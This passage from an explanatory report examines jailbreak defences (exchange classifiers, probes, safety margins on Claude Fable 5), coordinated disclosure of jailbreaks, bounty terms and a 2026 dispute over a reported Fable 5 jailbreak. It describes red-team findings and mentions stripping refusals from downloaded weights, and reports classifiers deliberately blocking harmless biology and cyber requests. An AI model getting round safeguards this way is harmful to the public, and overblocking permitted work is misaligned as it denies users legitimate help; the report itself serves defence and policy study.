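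The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be suitable for ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, which raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Kumari's figures of 86% and 4.4% come from automated tests of this version, so the system with the low refusal rate is not the one that people attacked for 3,000 hours.

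Anthropic has since tested that generation with human attackers too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found 13 serious vulnerabilities, four of which drew answers to every target question with half the detail an unprotected model would give. The main weakness was that the output classifier was given the reply without the request, and some replies are recognisably harmful only alongside the request.

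The successor therefore uses an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply in the context of the conversation as the model writes it. Cunningham and colleagues count a vulnerability as serious if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. They compared the systems by how often attackers found one:

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Rate per million queries |
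|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |

The rate halved, but the second row alone is weak evidence of improvement. At the old rate, attackers would have found about four vulnerabilities on average in 226,000 queries, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time by chance. The third row shows a similar rate over more than twice as many queries, which makes the improvement more convincing, although Anthropic had changed the questions and the payments by then.

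A single exchange classifier uses about 50% more compute than the older pair. Using two in sequence reduces this, because a small classifier reads every exchange and passes only about 10% to a larger one. The small classifier can be set to flag more exchanges, since a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal. Together with newer underlying models and a more efficient pipeline, this reduced the system's compute use by a factor of 5.4. The updated larger classifier alone cut it to a third.

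The final design uses a probe for the first check and combines a probe with a separate classifier for the second. The combination works better than either alone because probes and separate classifiers tend to make different mistakes. During training, the researchers average the probe's output over a run of neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word can't make a harmless reply look harmful. The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier and flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial.

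In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on it, nobody found a universal jailbreak that drew answers as detailed as an unprotected model's on all eight questions. One may still exist. Experts outside the bounty programme found one for the two-classifier system, with a great deal of effort and automated tools, although nobody in the programme had. All of these tests covered weapons questions, for which Anthropic could write fairly clear rules, and the same design might do worse where harmful and harmless requests look more alike.

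Classifiers can make an attack less useful even when they fail to stop it. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two styles of attack that had worked against the older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. This loss, known as a jailbreak tax, varied a good deal, however, and they expect attackers to find methods that reduce accuracy less.

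### Why most alarms are false

A detector's error rates can look excellent while most of its alarms are wrong, because harmful conversations are rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful, and a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest:

- harmful conversations flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- harmless conversations flagged: 999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000
- share of flags that are harmful: 95 / 5,095 ≈ 1.9%

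More than 98% of the people this detector flags have done nothing wrong. Catching all 100 harmful conversations would raise the share of correct flags to only about 2%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.05% would raise it to 16%. A developer with a detector like this therefore gains more from reducing false alarms than from catching the last few harmful conversations.

A second check on the flagged conversations also helps. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 90 of the 95 harmful conversations and only about 25 of the 5,000 harmless ones, so 78% of the remaining flags would be correct. In practice, the gain would be smaller because two classifiers trained on similar data often make the same mistakes. This is a good reason to pair a probe with a different kind of classifier.

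The harm from false alarms also depends on how the developer responds to a flag. Stopping one reply only slightly inconveniences a harmless user, who can rephrase the question. Closing accounts or contacting the police because of a single flag would be indefensible when 98% of the flags are wrong.

### The safety margin on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that the company's classifiers block on purpose. The bookshop could add a safety margin by forbidding its assistant to discuss the last three chapters, although only the final one names the murderer. A customer who talked the assistant into discussing the first of the three would get past the rule without learning the ending. Similarly, a minor jailbreak of Fable 5 may only get answers to requests within the margin, which give the attacker nothing dangerous.

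Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable 5's classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as making ransomware, and high-risk work that both attackers and professionals do, such as penetration testing. They allow many low-risk requests, such as looking for weaknesses that other tools can already find, but block a large fraction of them as part of the safety margin. They should allow ordinary defensive work, such as fixing known bugs, but sometimes block it by mistake.

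At launch, Anthropic set the margin for biology so wide that the classifiers blocked almost all biology questions. It reasoned that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. A blocked request goes to a less capable Claude model, so the user usually gets a weaker answer instead of none.

The safeguards still lowered benchmark scores considerably. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, which moved it from second place to 94th. On a test of longer tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% for those the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, which could explain some of the difference.

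Anthropic has since narrowed the margin for biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's constitution with experts' advice, described harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. People asking about symptoms or lab results should notice the difference, but professional work in areas such as virology remains blocked. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests but gives no figure, so outsiders can't tell whether the change weakened the protection.

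Users can tolerate a wide margin more easily if they know when they have hit it. If a safeguard is hidden, they can't tell a block from a poor answer, so they don't know when there is a mistake to report. Fable 5 had a separate safeguard for requests about developing frontier language models, which Anthropic at first kept hidden. The company later told Fortune (2026) that it had made the wrong trade-off and would make the safeguard visible, but warned of more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

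### What one company can't see

All of these defences work on what a single company receives. If someone divides a harmful task among several accounts, the company may have all the parts, but a monitor that reads one conversation at a time won't connect them. Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse after the fact, which might connect them. If the parts go to different companies, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, no company has the whole task. Only the user sees a part that runs on a downloaded model.

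Companies could see more by keeping conversations longer, linking accounts and pooling their records. But people ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages, debts and legal troubles, and a pooled archive would expose this to companies they never chose to deal with, and to anyone who broke in. Human review adds to the intrusion. With the detector in the example, reviewers would read about 5,000 harmless conversations to find 95 harmful ones, and a monitor that covers whole histories would show them more of each person's life. Some people in distress might also stop confiding in a chatbot if they thought a stranger would read what they wrote, and the chatbot would then have no chance to direct them to help.

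Some kinds of monitoring intrude less than others. A probe or classifier can check a conversation as it happens without anyone storing or reading it. If a company needs a longer record, it can keep brief notes for a limited time, as OpenAI does with its safety summaries. It seems reasonable to accept closer monitoring of requests for help with biological weapons than of requests for rude jokes or song lyrics, because the possible harm is much greater.

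Companies can also share descriptions of attacks without sharing the conversations. For example, Anthropic has promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. Sharing descriptions works well for a technique that another company's classifier could learn to recognise. It helps much less when an attacker divides a task into separate requests, because each request may be one that thousands of people make for ordinary reasons. Jones and colleagues recommend assessing what a new model adds to the models people can already use. For divided tasks, this may be more useful than wider monitoring, and it doesn't intrude on anyone's conversations.

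## Reporting a jailbreak responsibly

A developer can fix only the jailbreaks it knows about, and outsiders find many of them. Someone who finds one has to tell the developer without also telling people who would use it. The long-standing practice in software security is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or an agreed delay. Researchers are now trying to adapt this practice to language models, though it only partly fits them.

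### How software security handles a flaw

Someone who finds a flaw starts by sending the company enough detail to reproduce it. The finder then says nothing in public while the company confirms the problem and prepares a fix, a period called an embargo. Once customers have the fix, the finder and the company publish what was wrong so that users know to update and other programmers can avoid the same mistake.

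Responsible reporting requires the finder to wait for credit and the company to accept that the flaw will become public. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual confidentiality period as 90 days. Without an end date, the company could leave the flaw unrepaired and keep the finder waiting indefinitely.

Some flaws affect many companies, for instance when they all use the same code. The finder may not know which companies are affected, and a coordinator can help. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has accepted reports since 1988. The university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that reports arrive through the VINCE platform. Experts review them and, where a report warrants it, arrange disclosure with the affected companies.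 They can also give the flaw a number in CVE, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and publish a note about it, so that no single company can suppress the finding.

### Where jailbreaks differ

Suppose a customer finds a wording that makes the bookshop's assistant reveal the endings of detective novels. The customer tells the shop, which blocks it, but a slightly different wording still works. Two rival shops have assistants with the same weakness and are not told. The customer's proof is a screenshot that names the murderer, which would spoil the novel for anyone who saw it, even after all three shops had fixed their assistants.

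Jailbreaks raise all three of these difficulties. The developer has to train the model on more examples or adjust a classifier, because a language model has no particular lines of code to correct, as there often are with a software flaw. A variation of the jailbreak may still work afterwards. AISI, for example, found jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round of its testing.

Fixes are also harder to verify because a model's replies vary. Suppose a technique still succeeds on 14% of attempts after a fix. A finder who tries it 20 times will fail every time about 5% of the time, since 0.86^20 ≈ 0.05. Twenty failures therefore don't rule out a success rate of several per cent, which is enough for an attacker who can keep trying. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) recommends that reports state how often the unwanted output appears, which gives the developer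 a rate to compare with after the fix.

They also point out that a flaw in one model is often present in others. This can happen even when the companies share no code. Many products use another company's model without saying so, which makes it hard to list everyone who needs to know. If one company repairs its model and the finder then publishes, other companies' models are exposed.

The most unusual difficulty is that the proof is itself harmful. Working attack code is a rough equivalent in software security, but it loses most of its value once everyone has installed the fix. Instructions for making a weapon remain dangerous even after the developer repairs the model that produced them. Holding some kinds of evidence may even be a crime, so a well-meaning researcher could break the law by attaching a file to a report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for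 reporting AI flaws and found that only one, the AI Incident Database, gave guidance about child sexual abuse material.

### What the finder has to decide

The developer of the affected model is the obvious one to tell first. If the technique seems likely to work on other models, the finder also has to consider telling their developers, and a coordinator can reach companies where the finder has no contacts. But each additional recipient could leak the technique, so it makes sense to send most of them a description of the weakness and to give working prompts only to those who need them to reproduce the problem.

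Developers told the FLARE-AI researchers that, besides the model's name, they need its version, how the finder reached it (through an app, the API or another company's product) and the user's location, which affects what law applies. Most of the 12 systems didn't collect all of this in a standard form.

How long a researcher should wait before publishing depends on what the fix involves. A developer may be able to adjust a classifier fairly quickly, while retraining a model takes longer. Ninety days is a reasonable starting point, with an extension if the developer is making progress and a shorter wait if people are already using the technique to do harm. The researcher shouldn't extend the wait because the developer hasn't replied, since that would reward it for ignoring the report.

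Someone who finds a jailbreak can publish some parts of the discovery and hold back others, so publication involves several decisions. The timings in this table are one sensible arrangement, but no standard requires them.

| What the finder could publish | Who benefits | What an attacker learns | When publication seems reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a jailbreak exists | Users and officials, who can stop relying on the safeguard | That a search would succeed | Early, after giving the developer a chance to respond |
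| The class of weakness | Researchers, who can test other models and design defences | Where to search | After a fix or the agreed delay |
| Success rates | Customers comparing products | Which product is weakest | With the class of weakness |
| Working prompts | Researchers who want to repeat the test exactly | A ready-made tool | To vetted researchers first, and publicly only once the affected models resist them |
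| The model's harmful outputs | Experts judging how serious the flaw is | The dangerous information itself | Not publicly, if the information would still be dangerous after a fix |

A finder can usually make the public case without the last two rows. Readers don't need the answers themselves if the finder reports, for example, that a model gave detailed answers to eight of ten weapons questions, and includes the judging criteria and an outside expert's confirmation.

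### The self-harm study as an example

Before publishing, Schoene and Canca reported their results to the four companies whose chatbots had failed in at least one of the two test conversations (OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Anthropic), and all four acknowledged receipt. Companies whose chatbots the researchers hadn't tested may have had the same weakness, and there is no record that anyone told them.

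In the paper, the researchers say they left out the specific prompts for the strongest attacks and described the concepts behind them instead, following guidelines for reporting on suicide. They offered full transcripts to other researchers who asked and had approval from an institutional review board, the committee that checks whether research on people is ethical. They hoped to publish a complete version after the companies had fixed the problem.

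This was a careful approach in most respects. Coordinated disclosure normally protects users from attackers, but here the person who might use the technique is also the person it would hurt. Someone in crisis could come across the paper, which makes the case for withholding prompts and outputs particularly strong. The case for announcing the problem early is equally strong, because parents, clinicians and people who use chatbots for support could act on the warning without waiting for a fix.

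The researchers published before the repairs were complete. The first version of the paper appeared in July 2025, and the September version describes the problems as still being resolved. It doesn't state how long the companies had been given or what they had promised to do. An acknowledgement of receipt shows only that the message arrived. OpenAI has since changed how ChatGPT handles earlier signs of intent, but it is unclear whether the researchers' report prompted the change.

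The withholding was also only partial, since the paper still shows much of how the conversations went. Readers could have understood the finding with less. But other researchers need some access to check whether a fix works. Stamatis and colleagues, for example, needed both conversations for their rerun on newer OpenAI models. Requiring ethics approval is a sensible way to decide who gets access, although it excludes independent researchers and journalists who have no university committee to apply to.

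### The channels open in August 2026

Schoene and Canca at least received acknowledgements. Other people who found jailbreaks have had more trouble, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Barton-Cooper has found jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for OpenAI and others. Both would benefit from the better terms they propose for people who do this work, but they also have first-hand experience of the current terms.

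Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bounty programmes that pay for successful jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company then grades their submissions against criteria they haven't seen. Anthropic's terms, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote them, forbid participants to reveal jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without consent. OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover all prompts, outputs, findings and communications.

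These terms are stricter than an embargo because they have no end date. They also leave it unclear whether a researcher may tell a rival developer that the same technique works on its model. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty programme, has asked why anyone would sign such an agreement to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when payment isn't certain.

The companies have a good reason for some confidentiality. A bounty for weapons jailbreaks invites people to obtain the information that the safeguards are meant to withhold, and a participant who posted a working technique before the fix could help someone cause mass harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but object to how broad the confidentiality terms are, and their objection seems right. The danger justifies keeping weapons instructions secret permanently and delaying publication of the prompts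 for a long time, but it doesn't justify barring a researcher from saying, a year after the fix, that a universal jailbreak existed and how long the company took to fix it.

Anthropic has already adopted more open terms for one subject, cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. The programme, which runs on the bounty platform HackerOne, doesn't pay, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement, publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other affected companies.

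They attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the programme followed the US government's reported suspension of access to the model. The timing fits, but the two subjects also differ. Anthropic's post on Fable 5's safeguards cites the security community's long-held view that publishing software vulnerabilities responsibly helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can then fix them. Defenders can't patch a chemical weapon, which is a fair reason to be more careful with weapons outputs, though again not a reason to conceal for ever that a safeguard failed.

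According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes or have no such programme. Google's stated reason is that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it prefers to collect reports through its products. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues add that Google defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts reports of three, while reports about the content of a reply go elsewhere.

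Google's argument has some merit, because vulnerability programmes work best for flaws that a small team can confirm and fix. A company that paid for every report of a chatbot telling a rude joke would soon have more reports than it could handle. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that repairs don't always take so long, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. In experiments with Latent Guard, a few examples were enough to close one of the filter's gaps, which gives their argument some support.

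Google could offer a better way to report the problem, even if it is right about the repairs. Using the tools in its product, Barton-Cooper and Gleave could mark a reply as unsafe, but they received no acknowledgement and couldn't follow what happened next. They could also file a legal complaint about the content, but Google warns on the form that it may take no action. Neither tool has space to describe a technique that works across hundreds of questions. An address that specialists read, with a receipt and a named contact, would help even if the repair took a year.

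SpaceXAI gives an email address for safety problems. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, and says he received only an automated reply. His report included screenshots, some with redacted evidence of guidance on a chemical weapon. This is one person's account of one report, and the company may have acted on it without telling him. But a finder who hears nothing can't know whether to wait, write again or warn other people. Ten months later Barton-Cooper disclosed that the jailbreak existed and how the company had responded, but didn't describe the technique, which is about as much as a finder in his position can safely do.

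Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may contribute to such silence, because a company that records a danger gives future plaintiffs evidence that it knew. Legal scholars had raised this problem by 2024. The incentive is plausible, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer no case in which a company ignored a report for this reason, and having too many reports to answer would produce the same silence. Ignoring a report is also a poor legal strategy if the sender keeps a copy, since the copy could show that the company was told.

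Finders with contacts at developers do somewhat better. FAR.AI has contacts at many developers, and they listen to its findings. But Gleave says they dispute how serious a problem is, set their own timetables and don't promise to act. People without such contacts can still report to a third party such as CERT/CC or Mozilla's 0DIN, which both accept reports about any company's systems. However, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found that few AI researchers had heard of coordinators such as CERT/CC, and that only three of the 12 systems they surveyed accept anonymous reports.

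Nine of the 12 programmes surveyed allow some form of public disclosure, including those at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. This appears to contradict what Barton-Cooper and Gleave say about confidentiality. The likely explanation is that the survey covered the companies' general vulnerability programmes, while the strict confidentiality terms apply to the separate weapons bounties. Someone who finds a flaw therefore has to read the rules for that kind of flaw, because the company's general policy may be misleading.

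### Legal protection for finders

Someone who finds a jailbreak may also worry about reporting it, because getting the evidence usually breaks the company's terms of use. In 2024 Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two promises that companies could make to people who test their models in good faith, a legal safe harbour and a technical safe harbour.

Under the legal promise, a company would not sue researchers who follow its disclosure policy. It would treat their work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and would not use copyright law against them for bypassing technical protections. Under the technical promise, it would try not to suspend their accounts, and would offer an appeal and restore any accounts suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would test only permitted systems, report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, and keep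 the details confidential for the agreed period.

In 2024 there was some evidence of the problem, but not much. The researchers knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most of the details to protect the people involved. Their main public example was an artist whose account Midjourney repeatedly suspended while he was investigating whether its image generator copied protected work. They acknowledged that they had mostly spoken with people who had chosen to do safety research, so they couldn't count the people the rules had deterred.

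The legal promise deals fairly well with criminals who claim to be researchers, because it depends on conduct, which a court can examine afterwards. Someone who sold a jailbreak or used it to attack a hospital would have broken the rules and lost the protection. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the company shouldn't have sole discretion to decide who acted in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic had at the time, because it could then withdraw the promise from anyone who embarrassed it.

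The technical promise is harder to keep because an automated system that suspends accounts can't easily tell a researcher's weapons questions from a terrorist's. The proposal suggests that universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse of the researchers' accounts, or that the company could review suspensions afterwards. A researcher with a protected account can still receive the same refusals as everyone else, so a safe harbour doesn't have to weaken the safeguard under test.

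These promises also can't protect anyone from prosecution. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that good-faith security research should not lead to charges. But producing certain material is a crime whatever the purpose, and only governments can change those laws.

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal, although the researchers still thought its scope was ambiguous. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, uncertainty remains in 2026 because companies often exclude jailbreaks from the security programmes their legal promises apply to.

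### One report for many recipients

Legal protection doesn't help much if the finder has to fill in a dozen different forms. The 12 reporting systems in the FLARE-AI survey have forms with seven to 53 fields and use different categories for the same harms. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Many people will therefore tell only one company.

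In March 2025, Longpre and Appel proposed that people who find a flaw fill in a standard report that identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy it violates. The report would go to a new Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass it to the model's developer, the companies that host the model or build on it, and government agencies where relevant. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the delay before publication and consider requests for more time.

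FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, implements the standard report. Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A finder first says whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the site doesn't accept the report and directs the finder to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the finder must fill in only six fields, but can fill in up to 30 to give more detail.

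The finder then gets a report in a format that other organisations' software can read. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the affected system, but the finder chooses among them or downloads the report and sends it privately. The site doesn't keep a central copy by default, which is an important precaution because an archive of unrepaired jailbreaks would attract thieves. Some risk remains because every recipient stores a copy.

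FLARE-AI is connected to CERT/CC's VINCE platform, so experts there can check whether a flaw reported in one model also affects others. But the rest of the network is mostly unfinished. At its launch, Zhu and colleagues described the site as a demonstration that sent reports to only a few organisations. Security researchers tried early versions with real flaws they had found, which helped the designers remove confusing questions. Nobody has yet shown that the system leads to more reports or faster repairs, and the designers list testing this as future work.

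Submitting a report through a form doesn't ensure that the company reads it, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house. It would grade each jailbreak by a common standard, notify all affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time under an embargo, and pay the finder from a fund that the companies provide. It would then help the finder publish, and it would release figures on how often jailbreaks occur and how long each company takes to fix them.

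Notifying all the companies at once would keep one company's repair from exposing the rest, and publishing repair times would give companies a reason to answer. But the clearing house would depend on the companies for money and cooperation, and they could leave if it embarrassed them too often. It would also have to hold some of the most dangerous material in the field and vet everyone who submits it. CERT/CC's history suggests that companies can come to accept such a body, although most of its work involves flaws that a company can fully fix.

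In the meantime, companies could adopt several of the pair's smaller suggestions on their own. They could let researchers describe a jailbreak in general terms once it is fixed, publish their grading criteria, keep their programmes open all year, and allow researchers to warn governments and other developers. Anthropic's cyber programme already meets some of these conditions.

### What companies tell each other

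Companies can also share jailbreaks with each other. In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to do so. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement covers flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as suspected attackers, and model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum had earlier tried a simpler version, helping to notify researchers at other companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic had published.

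Members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged collections of jailbreaks by February 2026, according to its *Progress Update*. A jailbreak reported to only one company could therefore still reach the other members, if that company belongs to the Forum and chooses to share it. The six members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are not members, though the Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies.

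The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that the Forum keeps its information-sharing arrangement narrow because companies will share less if doing so could lead to a fine, a lawsuit or an advantage for a competitor. Members may therefore use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or planning tests. The Forum also warns against rules that would automatically require companies to report a near miss to a regulator because they had shared it.

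This is a reasonable concern, and rivals that exchange technical information also have to avoid breaking competition law. But a private exchange among companies can't replace disclosure to people outside it. The Forum says shared information has led to concrete improvements, but it describes none of them and gives no figures for how much members share. An outsider who reports a jailbreak to one member can't tell whether the report reached the other five. Publishing simple counts, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave request, would reveal no techniques and let outsiders judge whether the agreement has much effect.

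### Secrecy with and without a fix

If a developer can fix a jailbreak, coordinated disclosure works much as it does for software. Keeping the method secret briefly protects users while they can't protect themselves, and publishing it afterwards lets other developers test for the same weakness. Publishing the Crescendo method, for example, let outsiders test later models and defences against it.

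Secrecy becomes less useful the longer a flaw stays open, because someone else may find it. If, for example, there is a 10% chance each month that a hostile person discovers the technique independently, the chance that someone has done so is 27% after three months and 72% after a year. A three-month embargo that ends in a fix prevents most of the harm, but an embargo without a fix only postpones it while users and officials believe that the safeguard works. Hostile people are looking for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in their attacks.

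When no fix is available, a finder can disclose that the flaw exists without publishing a working prompt. Publishing the prompt would immediately make misuse almost certain and tell the public little more of use. Disclosing the flaw gives attackers very little, since AISI has found jailbreaks in every system it has tested and attackers can already assume there are more. But it lets a hospital or a government department reconsider how it uses the model, and it puts pressure on the developer to add other protections, such as closer monitoring or limits on who can use the affected abilities.

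Whether to publish the class of weakness is harder to decide. If a developer needs a year to retrain its model, describing the general method after 90 days would help attackers for nine months, but it would also let other researchers look for a defence, and they might find a better one than the developer would alone. Publishing is easy to justify when a jailbreak yields rude jokes or fictional violence. If it yields usable help with a biological weapon, the finder should probably share the method only with affected developers, relevant government bodies and vetted researchers while it still works.

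A developer can't repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so a prompt that works on one of them may work indefinitely. Still, keeping the prompt secret offers little protection, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals altogether without much compute, as Arditi and colleagues showed. The main reason to withhold the prompt is that it might also work on closed models. The finder can test this before deciding whether to publish it.

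When someone who finds a jailbreak rightly withholds both the prompts and the outputs, the public has only the finder's word that the flaw is serious, and perhaps the company's word that it isn't. Someone independent then has to examine the evidence in private and report how dangerous the flaw is.

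## Rating how serious a jailbreak is

In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was, and they had no agreed scale for rating it. The jailbreak affected Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public three days earlier, and the government's response left every user without access to the model. By November both Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum had published scales for rating jailbreaks. Both rate a jailbreak mainly by how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, an approach that suits cyberattacks better than some other harms.

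### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. Only trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work, received Mythos 5. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government hadn't objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

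On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the model had identified some software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. At least five other companies also contacted the administration. It's unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for its opinion.

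Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, at 1 p.m. they gave the company a 90-minute deadline. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Nolan describes this as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

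The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after users had waited about 19 days. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* gives 18 days, the time until the controls ended. The headline of Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, rounds the wait down further.

The order gave no specific details of the security concern. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, later said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the problem as isolated. Officials also considered the underlying model unusually dangerous and said that no other model on the market posed a comparable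 threat. Semafor reported that the government suspected a China-linked group of using the jailbreak, but Nolan notes that the evidence for this was unclear. Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only minor, previously known vulnerabilities. *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access Following US Export Control* (2026) reports that the company called the order a misunderstanding and warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Many less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also find them, and all eight models it tried could write the same demonstration.

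These tests are good evidence that the outputs in the report were not especially dangerous. They are weaker evidence about the technique, which might also have worked on harder problems. To rule this out, someone would need to try the technique on vulnerabilities that only a Mythos-level model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no Mythos-level abilities, but it doesn't describe such a test.

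Katie Moussouris, the bug-bounty specialist, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, because defenders need this kind of help from AI. Dean Ball, a policy expert who had briefly served in the Trump administration, couldn't tell whether the order targeted Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models, though Sacks denied any connection. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the jailbreak as "alleged" and narrow, but still consider limited jailbreaks in high-risk areas dangerous.

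Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

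Withdrawing the model was a damaging mistake if the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic claims, but leaving it available would have been wrong if the officials were right. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using the model. The two sides compared their assessments over a day of phone calls, and they needed a better method.

### Anthropic's draft scale

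Developers will continue to need ratings because they don't expect to eliminate jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. The proof doesn't cover how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find or how much damage they could do, so developers still have to decide which ones to fix first.

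In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. One of the scale's four axes, capability gain (*G*), measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that speeds up experts considerably, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score falls if much of the output is wrong and only an expert could pick out the useful part.

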